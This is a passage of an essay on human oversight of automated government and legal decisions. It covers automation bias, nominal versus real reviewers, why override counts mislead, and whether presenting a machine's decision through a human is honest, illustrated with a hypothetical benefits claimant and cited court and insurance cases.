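The Delft evidence is still thin. About 110 people read about each kind of decider, enough to detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers varied the decider but did not separately vary qualities such as kindness and honesty. People who think an official is kind will often think the official is honest too, so a statistical model can easily attribute an effect to the wrong quality. Tyler's work on courts, where popular legitimacy depended heavily on whether judges seemed to care,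 points the other way.

In an exploratory analysis, participants' agreement with the city's policy also seemed to affect their fairness ratings through perceived integrity. If the same is true of benefits, a claimant who thinks the agency's 50 percent cut-off is wrong may doubt the honesty of whoever applies it, even after a courteous telephone call.

### A human manager with the machine's ratings

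An experiment with real pay suggests that people could find a machine's unfavorable decision harder to accept when a human delivers it. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. Each of 382 players made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The human managers were skilled players, and some of them received a recommendation from a rule-based AI before rating.

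| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with the rule-based AI's advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

Workers with a human manager found a rating much less fair when it was below their own opinion of their skill. Workers with the rule-based AI reacted less to such ratings, and on average they found its evaluations as fair as the human's even though they earned 40 percent less. But the AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings was even harsher, and workers found it less fair.

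When a human manager passed on ratings that the AI had influenced, perceived fairness again depended on how disappointed people were. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are slower to see disrespect in an impersonal system. If so, Ruth's caseworker could make a statistical refusal feel personal again. Average perceived fairness was also lower when the AI advised the manager than when the manager had no advice, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

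The advised managers did more than deliver the AI's decisions, however. They gave "intermediate" ratings for 52 percent of attempts, while the AI gave them for 88 percent. If the AI recommended that rating to the managers as often as it gave it itself, they must have departed from its advice at least 36 percent of the time, so workers had good reason to hold them responsible. Dong and colleagues also compared each arrangement only with the unadvised human managers, which leaves open whether the advised managers and the rule-based AI differed from each other. And they switched off the chat between managers and workers, so no manager could explain a low rating or soften it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of putting a human's name on a decision without the human manner that is supposed to be all a messenger adds.

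### Machines that announce human rulings

Arizona's Supreme Court uses AI to deliver decisions made by humans. In March 2025 it introduced Daniel and Victoria, two AI-generated video presenters that announce the justices' rulings to the public. People at the court prepare the text that the avatars read out. The court hoped to make its work easier to understand and to strengthen public trust.

It is unknown whether the avatars help, and it is hard to find out because they present all the court's rulings, which leaves no similar set with a human presenter for comparison. Based on the invented ratings, the avatars should make rulings seem about 0.4 points less fair if people want a human presence, but should make almost no difference if people want human authority. Most viewers also have no case of their own, and a clear two-minute video may suit them better than it would suit a litigant who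 has just lost.

An avatar, unlike a human announcer, may lead viewers to conclude that an AI wrote the ruling and to judge the court as if a machine had decided. Ruth could make the opposite mistake and believe that her caseworker made a decision that a machine made. Any test of an avatar should ask viewers who they believe decided the case, and include a version in which the presenter states plainly that the justices did.

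Ruth's agency is better placed to run a test because it can change who delivers a decision without changing the decision itself. It could randomly assign claimants refused by its software to hear from either a caseworker or an automated voice, and tell both groups that software made the decision. If 30 percent of claimants normally appeal, the agency would need about 290 people in each group to detect a fall to 20 percent, and about 3,550 in each group to detect a fall to 27 percent.

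Appeals could also go up, since a caseworker who answers questions may explain how to appeal. A rise or a fall could be good or bad for claimants. The agency would have to check a random sample of refusals in both groups, including those that nobody appealed, to learn whether the caller had helped people with wrongly refused claims to appeal or had talked them out of it.

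## Whether the human who signs changes any decisions

In the hybrid-court experiments, onlookers gave high fairness ratings even when the judge barely examined the case. If claimants react the same way, Ruth's agency can satisfy her with a reviewer who never changes anything. The agency could not detect this from satisfaction scores, so it would have to check whether its reviewers change any decisions.

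### Automation bias and the conditions of real review

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice and neglect other information. It can make people miss a problem that the machine did not flag, or follow wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. Ruth's reviewer might not open the surgeon's letter because the software marked the file as routine, or she might read the letter, see that it contradicts the refusal, and trust the 38 percent anyway. Agreeing with the machine is not a bias in itself, because a reviewer who agrees with a model that is usually right will usually be right too.

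In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, warns that a judge may become anchored to a machine's answer, or accept it because it matches what she already believes. He tested a drafting tool on a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He ran the test after publishing his own ruling on the claim, so the draft could not influence him. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant.

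Models have improved a great deal since then, but Rodriguez also noticed a problem that better drafting would not remove. The two sides disagreed about which legal standard applied, and the tool chose the same one he had, but he suspects it did so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A reviewer who checked only the choice of standard would have found nothing wrong.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. They also list ways in which oversight fails, including fatigue, overload, too little time, outputs that nobody can interpret, a lack of courage, and pressure from the workplace. In a benefits office, a real review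 would need at least four things:

- Time. Ruth's reviewer must be able to read the file. Forty seconds is long enough to check that the name on the letter is right.
- Information. She needs the evidence itself, including the scan that the model had no field for, and some idea of where the model tends to go wrong.
- Authority. She can change the result without first persuading somebody else.
- No penalty for disagreeing. If one click confirms a refusal but overturning it takes a two-page justification, and her manager counts the files she clears, she loses by disagreeing even when she is right.

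Chiodo and colleagues also describe these arrangements mathematically, as a computer program that pauses for a person to answer a question. They call the question a real query only if different answers can lead to different results. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program run or stop it. In an "endpoint action" there is one real query, at the end, and the answer is the decision. An "involved interaction" has several, with no limit fixed in advance.

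An official who can only hold back Ruth's letter is a monitor. Ruth's nominal reviewer and her real reviewer both count as endpoint actions, because each may write "grant" or "refuse" and the agency will do what she writes. The formal model treats the person as a function from questions to answers, and the nominal reviewer's function returns whatever the machine proposed. A system's design can therefore guarantee that a reviewer is able to change a decision, but only evidence about her behaviour can show whether she does.

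### From human-oversight policies to evidence from courts

Lawmakers mostly assumed that the human who signs would change some decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals, on how humans should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does.

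Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Most research suggested that people could not reliably provide the required oversight. As a result, the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval.

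Four years later, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that American courts use in bail, sentencing and parole. They concluded that the scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and in several of the studies judges often overrode them.

Their framework explains why a human might or might not improve on a machine. Suppose the court wants to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that nobody entered in the system, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. The judge improves the prediction when she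 uses U well and worsens it when she responds to ε. In Ruth's case, the scan is part of U, and her reviewer's dislike of the tone of her covering letter would be part of ε.

### The Dane County trial and other studies of judges

The best test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and others analysed. Judges decided whether to release arrested people on a signature or to require a small or large cash bond. In some of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge received a score and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that adds up points for nine factors. In the rest, the judge decided without the score or recommendation.

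Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting that someone would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. There was also no significant difference among men, among women, or within racial groups. If half the cases came with a recommendation, the trial would usually have detected a change of about six percentage points in an outcome that occurs 30 percent of the time. It could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

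The 70 percent figure overstates how often the formula changed a judge's mind, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. Ben-Michael's team also estimated that judges in this county would have made more mistakes by always following the formula than by deciding without it, mainly because they would have required cash bonds that were not needed.

Other studies suggest that the quality of overrides varies a lot:

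- In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from a sentencing recommendation. Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendation would predict. The influence of the recommendations also shrank over time, which is the opposite of what automation bias would lead one to expect.
- Angelova and co-authors studied 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.
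- Jon Kleinberg's team found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

Observational studies look a little more favourable to the scores. A pooled analysis of 22 of them found that courts that adopted risk tools jailed somewhat fewer people and had somewhat less reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

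Green doubted that people correct a machine's mistakes, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's later review found that judges don't defer to the machine. Both can be true if judges often override the formula for poor reasons.

These findings may not carry over to Ruth's agency. Judges have more independence than a benefits official with sixty files to clear. The formulas were also crude, and judges had little reason to be impressed by them. A current language model can write several fluent pages explaining why Ruth should lose, which could be much harder to resist than a score.

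### Why an override count proves little

An agency that wants to prove its reviewers are real may publish how many machine decisions they reverse, but a high count can look like vigorous oversight even when the reviewers add errors. Suppose the model decides 1,000 yes-or-no claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer goes through them and reverses 50 decisions, of which 20 were wrong and 30 were correct. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 110.

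In a yes-or-no case, every reversal either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewer has removed 20 errors and added 30, so the total has risen from 100 to 110 and claimants as a group are worse off than before she started.

The reviewer finds four times as many errors as someone who picked 50 files at random, who would expect to find five. Her reversals still don't reduce the total number of errors, because that would require more than half of the decisions she reverses to be wrong. The table compares her with some alternatives.

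| Reviewer | Reversals | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses only the clearest mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| The reviewer above | 50 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Picks files at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Has time to ring the surgeon | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

Three of these reviewers each override 5 percent of decisions, but they leave the agency with 70, 110 and 140 errors. The reviewer who overrides 1 percent leaves fewer errors than two of them. Even a rate of zero is ambiguous, because a careful reviewer may have read every file and found nothing she could improve.

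Frequent overrides are harder to justify when the model is more accurate. If a model made ten errors in 1,000 claims, a reviewer who reversed 50 decisions would correct at most ten and introduce at least 40 new errors, leaving at least four times as many as before.

Counting all errors equally can also mislead. Suppose the 20 corrected errors were all wrongful refusals, and the 30 new ones are all payments to people who don't qualify. Total errors have gone up by ten, but 20 people now get money they are legally entitled to. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should want this reviewer. Bail judges face the same choice, and stricter ones accept more needless jailing to prevent some crimes.

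All of this requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and agencies rarely do. Researchers who study bail have the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ruth's agency could ask experienced examiners to decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the model's score or the reviewer's answer. It could also add files with known errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

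### Managers and documents with planted errors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents that contained planted errors. They told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical in all three groups. The analysis covers 813 managers.

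The researchers scored accuracy with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that she flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The reviewer who reversed 50 of the 1,000 claims had a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.2, so her F1 would be 0.27. Managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts had an average F1 of only 0.48 out of a possible 1, even though they had experience reviewing such documents, knew their task was to check them, and had about four minutes for each.

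On average, the label made no significant difference to the score. But among managers whose own firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts (23 percent of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey), the "AI employee" label lowered the score by about 0.07 from 0.44, or 16 percent. These managers also assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and gave the AI about eight points more. In a separate interview, one manager said of AI errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

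The subgroup is small. If it made up the same share of those who finished, it had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each label. Firms also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so managers at firms that do may differ from the rest in other ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or use of AI. The result is a reason to test whether the name an agency gives its software affects officials, but not yet to expect that a name like ALEX-3 makes them careless.

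In the same experiment, managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. When asking was free, 98 percent of the comparison group did. When the researchers paid managers who had missed most of the errors for asking and penalised those who had already caught most of them, only 45 percent asked. Similarly, an official who loses time or standing whenever she queries the machine needlessly may stop querying it when she should.

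### How federal judges use AI

Most of the research on judges concerns simple scores, but judges now also have language models. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the United States in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62 percent of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one at least weekly.

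Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, 30 percent said they used AI for legal research, the most common use, and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Two (1.8 percent) said they used it to "make decisions" and five (4.5 percent) to "inform decisions". Two used it to draft orders or other documents filed in cases. A broader "decision making" category, at 10.9 percent, includes judges who used AI only to prepare questions for a hearing.

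These small numbers are uncertain. Even if the judges who replied were typical, two out of 110 is compatible with a true share of about 0.2 to 6.4 percent. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives a margin of error of about nine points for the overall results. Judges who dislike admitting to AI use may have been less likely to reply. Some answers were also inconsistent, since 15 judges who said they did not use AI in their work had just named a tool they used.

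The survey is also a year old, and use has probably grown since. Judges may not know how their own staff use AI. They reported that 40 percent of their staffs used it for legal research, and a few admitted they did not know whether their staff used it at all. One judge said a clerk, out of curiosity, had an AI write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. A quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 61 percent had not been offered training or were unsure whether they had been.

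The low figure for making decisions is only partly reassuring. A judge who reads an AI's summary of the evidence and then decides by herself still depends on which evidence the AI included. She may never learn that the summary left something out, just as an official who sees only the model's inputs will not learn about Ruth's scan.

### Two court orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced after their staff had used AI. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against his chambers' policy. The court issued the opinion on June 30. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, defence lawyers wrote on July 22 that the opinion attributed quotations to the defendants that they had never said, included quotations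 that did not appear in the cited cases, and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

In Mississippi, Wingate (2025) reported that a law clerk had used a tool called Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. According to Grassley (2025), the order of July 20, 2025 named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, and relied on declarations by four people who did not appear in the record. Judge Wingate replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction.

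The two cases are poor evidence of automation bias, because neither judge's letter describes reading the AI's work and believing it. Both judges wrote that the draft had gone out before the usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". The office procedure for having someone read the draft carefully had failed, and until the lawyers complained, nobody outside could tell that from the order.

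Correcting the errors did not necessarily change the outcome. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals filed a new opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Wingate maintained that the mistakes in his order did not affect its core legal reasoning. A reviewer can therefore do useful work without reversing any decisions, which is another reason not to judge her by how often she does.

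The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that both judges tightened their procedures. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and printed copies of every case cited, and Neals has put his ban on AI drafting into writing. Printing the cases should catch invented ones, but it will not catch a draft that weighs real cases badly. On July 31, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had sent all federal courts interim guidance warning against delegating decisions to AI and recommending that users independently verify everything it produces.

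In both cases, lawyers for the other side had the skill and the incentive to check every quotation. Ruth has no lawyer, and the agency has no opponent who gains by finding its mistakes. If her letter cited a medical report that did not exist, she might be the only person who could notice.

### Bulk denials at an insurance company

In 2023, patients sued Cigna, a large American health insurer that uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Judge Dale Drozd summarises their complaint in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). They allege that the software flags treatments that do not match set criteria, and that doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands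 without opening the patients' files. According to the complaint, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours in total. Nobody can judge a patient's medical needs that quickly, so if the figure is right, the doctors did little more than sign. The denials could still have been correct, because a rule that compares a procedure with a list of diagnoses can apply the policy correctly, and a doctor who spent an hour on a case might reach the same result.

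The 1.2-second figure is still an allegation, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. Drozd did make one factual finding in Cigna's favour, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had declared that patients whose claims PxDx rejects receive a separate letter and that these three had no such letter, and the plaintiffs produced no evidence against this. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first plaintiff named in the case, who says that Cigna wrongly refused to pay for an ultrasound.

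Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, names two remaining plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were still questioning its witnesses. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, and has not yet ruled on how closely the doctors looked at the claims they denied.

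## Whether presenting a machine's decision through a human is honest

If the court finds that Cigna's doctors hardly looked at the claims but that every denial was correct, the patients will have lost no money that Cigna owed them. They could still complain that the company passed off a computer's work as a doctor's judgement. That complaint is about honesty, so error rates and satisfaction scores can't settle it.

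Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted his score from the COMPAS program and sentenced him in the maximum range, although the program's maker warned against using it for sentencing. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) accept that Loomis may have received the same sentence without the score. They argue that the court still wronged him, because he could not learn how the program assessed him and use that knowledge to make his case. They see deception as a related wrong because it bypasses a person's ability to act on her own reasons.

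Ruth is in a similar position, since the agency refuses her claim in all five arrangements. If it misleads her about who decided, it harms her ability to choose whether to appeal, ask what the model knew about her, or give up.

### Humans who decide and humans who only appear to

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) separate two questions that debates about oversight usually merge: whether a human can influence a decision and whether a human appears to. They count a human as "in the loop" when a machine first sorts the cases but a person has meaningful influence over particular ones, up to overriding the machine. People who only designed or trained the system don't count. The possible answers to the two questions give four kinds of system, and versions of Ruth's refusal can illustrate each.

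| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to** | Manifest humanity: an official weighs the model's score, refuses the claim and tells Ruth so | Skeuomorphic humanity: a caseworker rings Ruth with a result he cannot change |
| **No human appears to** | Faux automation: an official spends an hour on the file, and Ruth gets an unsigned form letter | Full automation: a notice tells Ruth that software refused her claim |

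A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep for appearance after it has lost its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the word to chatbots that pass as people and to real people who have no influence over the result they announce.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office. A driver who wants to register a car shows proof of insurance on his phone, but the rules require paper. Because a person gives him the bad news, he understandably thinks a good argument or a moving story might change her mind, but she has no authority to make an exception. Connecticut later began accepting digital cards, which they say made the system more forgiving without making it more human. The clerk still cannot make an exception for a driver with a different problem.

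This story could have happened without a computer, so the problem is older than automated decisions. Software makes it more common because it lets an agency remove judgement from many more jobs while keeping the people who used to exercise it.

The nominal reviewer does not fit neatly in the table, because she has little real influence on the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way split obscures cases in which people correctly see that a human is involved but misunderstand her role. This may be the easiest way for an agency to mislead claimants, because it can do so without saying anything false.

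One of the two harms Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe is to the person who wants to contest the decision. If Ruth tells the caseworker about her scan and he says he is sorry, she may think she has made her objection and let the deadline for an appeal pass. The cold notice would have served her better in one respect, because it stated that no official had opened the file, which is a strong reason to appeal. A sympathetic phone call can hide that fact from her.

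The other harm is to the public's control over automation. If every refusal carries an official's signature, legislators who hear that refusals are too harsh may order training for officials, although the fault lies in a model with no field for scans. Voters also can't debate what they want. They might decide that software should handle these claims openly, that the agency should hire officials to decide them, or that a human manner is worth keeping even where software decides, as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest it might be in care robots for ill and elderly people.

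Faux automation misdirects complaints in the opposite way. If people think software removes posts from a social network when low-paid workers actually do it, they blame the technology for human mistakes. If Choi and Chao are right that people sometimes take bad news better from a machine, a benefits official who has refused a claim also has a motive to blame the computer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues doubt that this pretence is ever justified, because people are entitled to know how their world works and usually care which human judged them.

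### What a claimant infers from a human face

When an official contacts Ruth about her claim, she can reasonably infer that someone considered her case, that someone can change the result, and that someone is accountable for it. The official doesn't have to say so, because people know from ordinary experience of offices that refusing a claim used to require a person to read it. The table shows which of these inferences are true when the agency adds no further explanation.

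| Arrangement | Someone considered the case | The person she deals with can change the result | A person answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | False, but she has no reason to believe it | False, but she has no reason to believe it | False, but she has no reason to believe it |
| Messenger | False | False | False |
| Nominal reviewer | Barely true | True on paper | True on paper |
| Real reviewer | True | True | True |
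| Official with machine advice | True | True | True |

The notice is the least comforting arrangement, but it misleads Ruth less than the messenger or the nominal reviewer does. It can still mislead her if the agency writes as though the software acted alone, since people chose the model and set the cut-off at 50 percent. Rubel and colleagues call it agency laundering when people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by attributing it to an algorithm. An agency could combine this with human-washing by having an official sign the refusal and then blaming the model when a journalist asks.

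The messenger's case is the worst in the table and the easiest to fix. He could begin his call by saying that software made the decision, that he can't change it, and that an official with the power to change it will read any appeal. Ruth would still hear a kind voice, and she would know whom to argue with. The caseworker misleads her if he lets her assume he has his usual role, but the human voice alone does not.

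The nominal reviewer's case is harder to repair because the obvious sentence, "an official has reviewed your claim", is already true. A garage also tells the truth if it says "a mechanic has looked at your brakes" after he glanced at the wheels from across the yard. But the customer assumes the garage mentioned the mechanic for a reason, and the only reason that makes sense is that he could have found a fault, so she concludes that he checked. The garage knows she will conclude this and benefits from it.

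A simple way to detect such a statement is to add the missing fact. Suppose the agency tells Ruth that "an official reviewed your claim". If it would be embarrassed to add "for about forty seconds", the statement reassures her only because she believes something false. An agency whose official spent about an hour on the claim would be happy to say so.

The nominal reviewer's work even counts as human intervention under Yurrita and colleagues' definition if she has the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. But practical obstacles make it hard for her to change the result.

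When a real reviewer or an official advised by a machine judges Ruth's case, she is not misled about whether a person judged her, but a letter that leaves out the model may still make her think the official decided without a machine's help. An honest arrangement can also become dishonest without anyone deciding to deceive. An agency might start by spending an hour on each file, lose staff, and five years later send the same letter after a forty-second review. Ruth is then as misled as she would be if the managers had planned a façade, though they are less to blame.

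### Softening the blow, easing the change and signing for it

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also give reasons for keeping a human face on an automated process. One is that people may need a person to break grave news. In 2019 a hospital patient learned from a doctor, speaking by video link on a robot's screen, that he did not have long to live. His family was upset, and a relative said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Since the doctor was a real person, the family objected to how he gave the news, and a different messenger would not have changed the prognosis.

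This supports giving Ruth a caseworker, but he has to explain that he can't change the decision. A doctor who delivers a bad prognosis misleads nobody about his power, because everyone knows he can't take the illness away. The agency could withdraw its refusal, however, so Ruth has good reason to think that its employee might.

Presenting a machine's decision through a human can also ease people into a new technology. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues retell a story, possibly apocryphal, that a cake mix needing only water sold badly until the company changed it so that home bakers added fresh eggs. The egg did some good and left the baker hardly worse off. A nominal reviewer is closer to the placebo buttons that give people a false sense of control over lift doors or pedestrian crossings. Easing the transition also justifies a façade only for a while, and an agency has little reason to remove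 one that takes forty seconds a file. By the time it does, claimants may have grown used to a kind of automation they would have rejected if they had seen it.

A third defence is based on an analogy with the law on judges, which protects appearances for their own sake. An American judge may have to step aside from a case because she seems biased, even if she is fair, so perhaps seeming human matters too. But the recusal rule requires judges to be impartial as well as seem so, whereas human-washing gives claimants the appearance of a human decision in place of a real one.

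The most interesting defence compares the official to a judge who signs an opinion drafted by a law clerk. Judges do this regularly, the ruling is still theirs, and few people call it deceit. On this view, an official who signs a machine's draft likewise becomes responsible for it. Her signature can make it true that someone answers for the decision, but not that someone considered the case.

The analogy works well for the real reviewer and the official with machine advice. A judge can honestly sign a clerk's draft because she decides the outcome or discusses it with the clerk, reads the draft, and rewrites what she disagrees with. A judge who signed sixty unread drafts in forty minutes would mislead the parties as badly as Ruth's nominal reviewer does, even though humans wrote every word. Whether the signer made the decision her own is therefore a better test of the signature's honesty than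 who wrote the draft.

Whether a clerk or software wrote a draft still matters when the person signing it doesn't read it. A clerk has at least thought about the case, but if software wrote the draft, nobody has. Software can also produce drafts as fast as anyone can sign them, while a careless judge can approve only as many as a clerk can write.

Courts can also take responsibility without naming an individual, by issuing a per curiam opinion in the name of the whole court. An agency could similarly write that it made the decision using software and that it answers for any mistakes. That would give Ruth a more truthful account of who is responsible than the signature of an official who spent forty seconds on her file.

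### Whether the gain would survive publicity

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that the benefits of a human façade may sometimes outweigh the deception. But they argue that nobody can weigh the two without knowing about the deception. An agency that hides its methods makes itself the only judge of whether hiding them is worthwhile.

This suggests a publicity test, in which the agency describes the arrangement accurately to the people it affects and checks whether they still accept decisions more readily from a person than from a notice. If they do, the agency had no need to mislead them. If the advantage disappears, the extra acceptance depended on a false belief.

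Using a human messenger might be acceptable if the messenger is honest. The students in the 1990 workload experiment who valued speaking after the decision knew it would change nothing, so false hope cannot explain the whole benefit of speaking.

The nominal reviewer does better on this test than her critics might expect, since onlookers rated the hybrid court highly even though they knew that the judge's review was brief. But "brief" understates how short a forty-second review is, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged a school board that usually just followed the algorithm more harshly. An agency could pass the test by describing its review in mild terms, so the description should have to include the number of files and the time spent on each.

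It also matters who learns the truth. Suppose the agency publishes its average review time in an annual report that Ruth never reads. Legislators and journalists can debate the policy, which repairs much of the harm to public control, but Ruth still doesn't know she has good reason to appeal. The clerk analogy has the same weakness, since lawyers know that clerks draft opinions but many litigants probably don't.

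Passing the test is not enough to justify an arrangement, because people can knowingly put up with a process that treats them badly, especially if they see no alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, when the real issue is what entitles those who control the systems to decide.

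Rubel and colleagues propose a stricter standard, that the people affected could reasonably endorse the procedure. They apply it to the public schools of Washington, D.C., which fired teachers whose scores on an evaluation tool called IMPACT fell in roughly the bottom 2 percent in 2010 and the bottom 5 percent a year later. Much of a teacher's score depended on pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for only 1 to 14 percent of the variation in such results. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse the tool, because it was unreliable, it penalized them for their pupils' poverty, and their jobs were at stake. Telling every teacher exactly how the tool worked would not have fixed these problems. Ruth could make a similar objection to a model that ignores her best evidence, even if the agency described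 the model openly.

### Judgement by someone who could stand in your place

Accuracy is the usual reason for wanting a human to consider a case, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that reason to weaken as machines improve. They defend human judgement on the ground of democratic equality, arguing that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that judge and judged could, in a meaningful sense, swap places. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day stand trial under the same law. On this account, the legal system will not be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

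The official who considers Ruth's claim could injure her own spine next year and have to claim the same benefit, which software never could. This argument doesn't support using a nominal reviewer, though. She is as vulnerable as any other official, but her vulnerability affects nothing if she does no judging, so hiring her doesn't serve democratic equality.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if the purpose of role-reversal is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never bear, a strict law and a good appeal system might do as well. This reply works only if people have no further interest in being judged by an equal. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think people do have such an interest, and no experiment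 can settle whether they are right.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Mercy matters less in a benefits office than in a criminal court, since Ruth is asking for what the law gives her, not to be spared a punishment. It would matter more to someone who missed a deadline because her husband had just died.

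### The limits of machine judgement

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), give more practical reasons for wanting a person to consider the case. They argue that humans and machines decide in different ways, so bad human decisions don't show, as is commonly argued, that machines must decide better. Algorithms favour what an institution can count. They also can't settle questions of value. A program can estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but how much that risk should affect his sentence depends on what punishment is for.

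Ruth's refusal involves a question of this kind. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the agency refuses a person who has a 49 percent chance of meeting the legal test. With a lower cut-off, it would pay more people who don't qualify and wrongly refuse fewer who do. Somebody chose how to weigh one mistake against the other, and nobody reconsiders that choice when handling Ruth's file.

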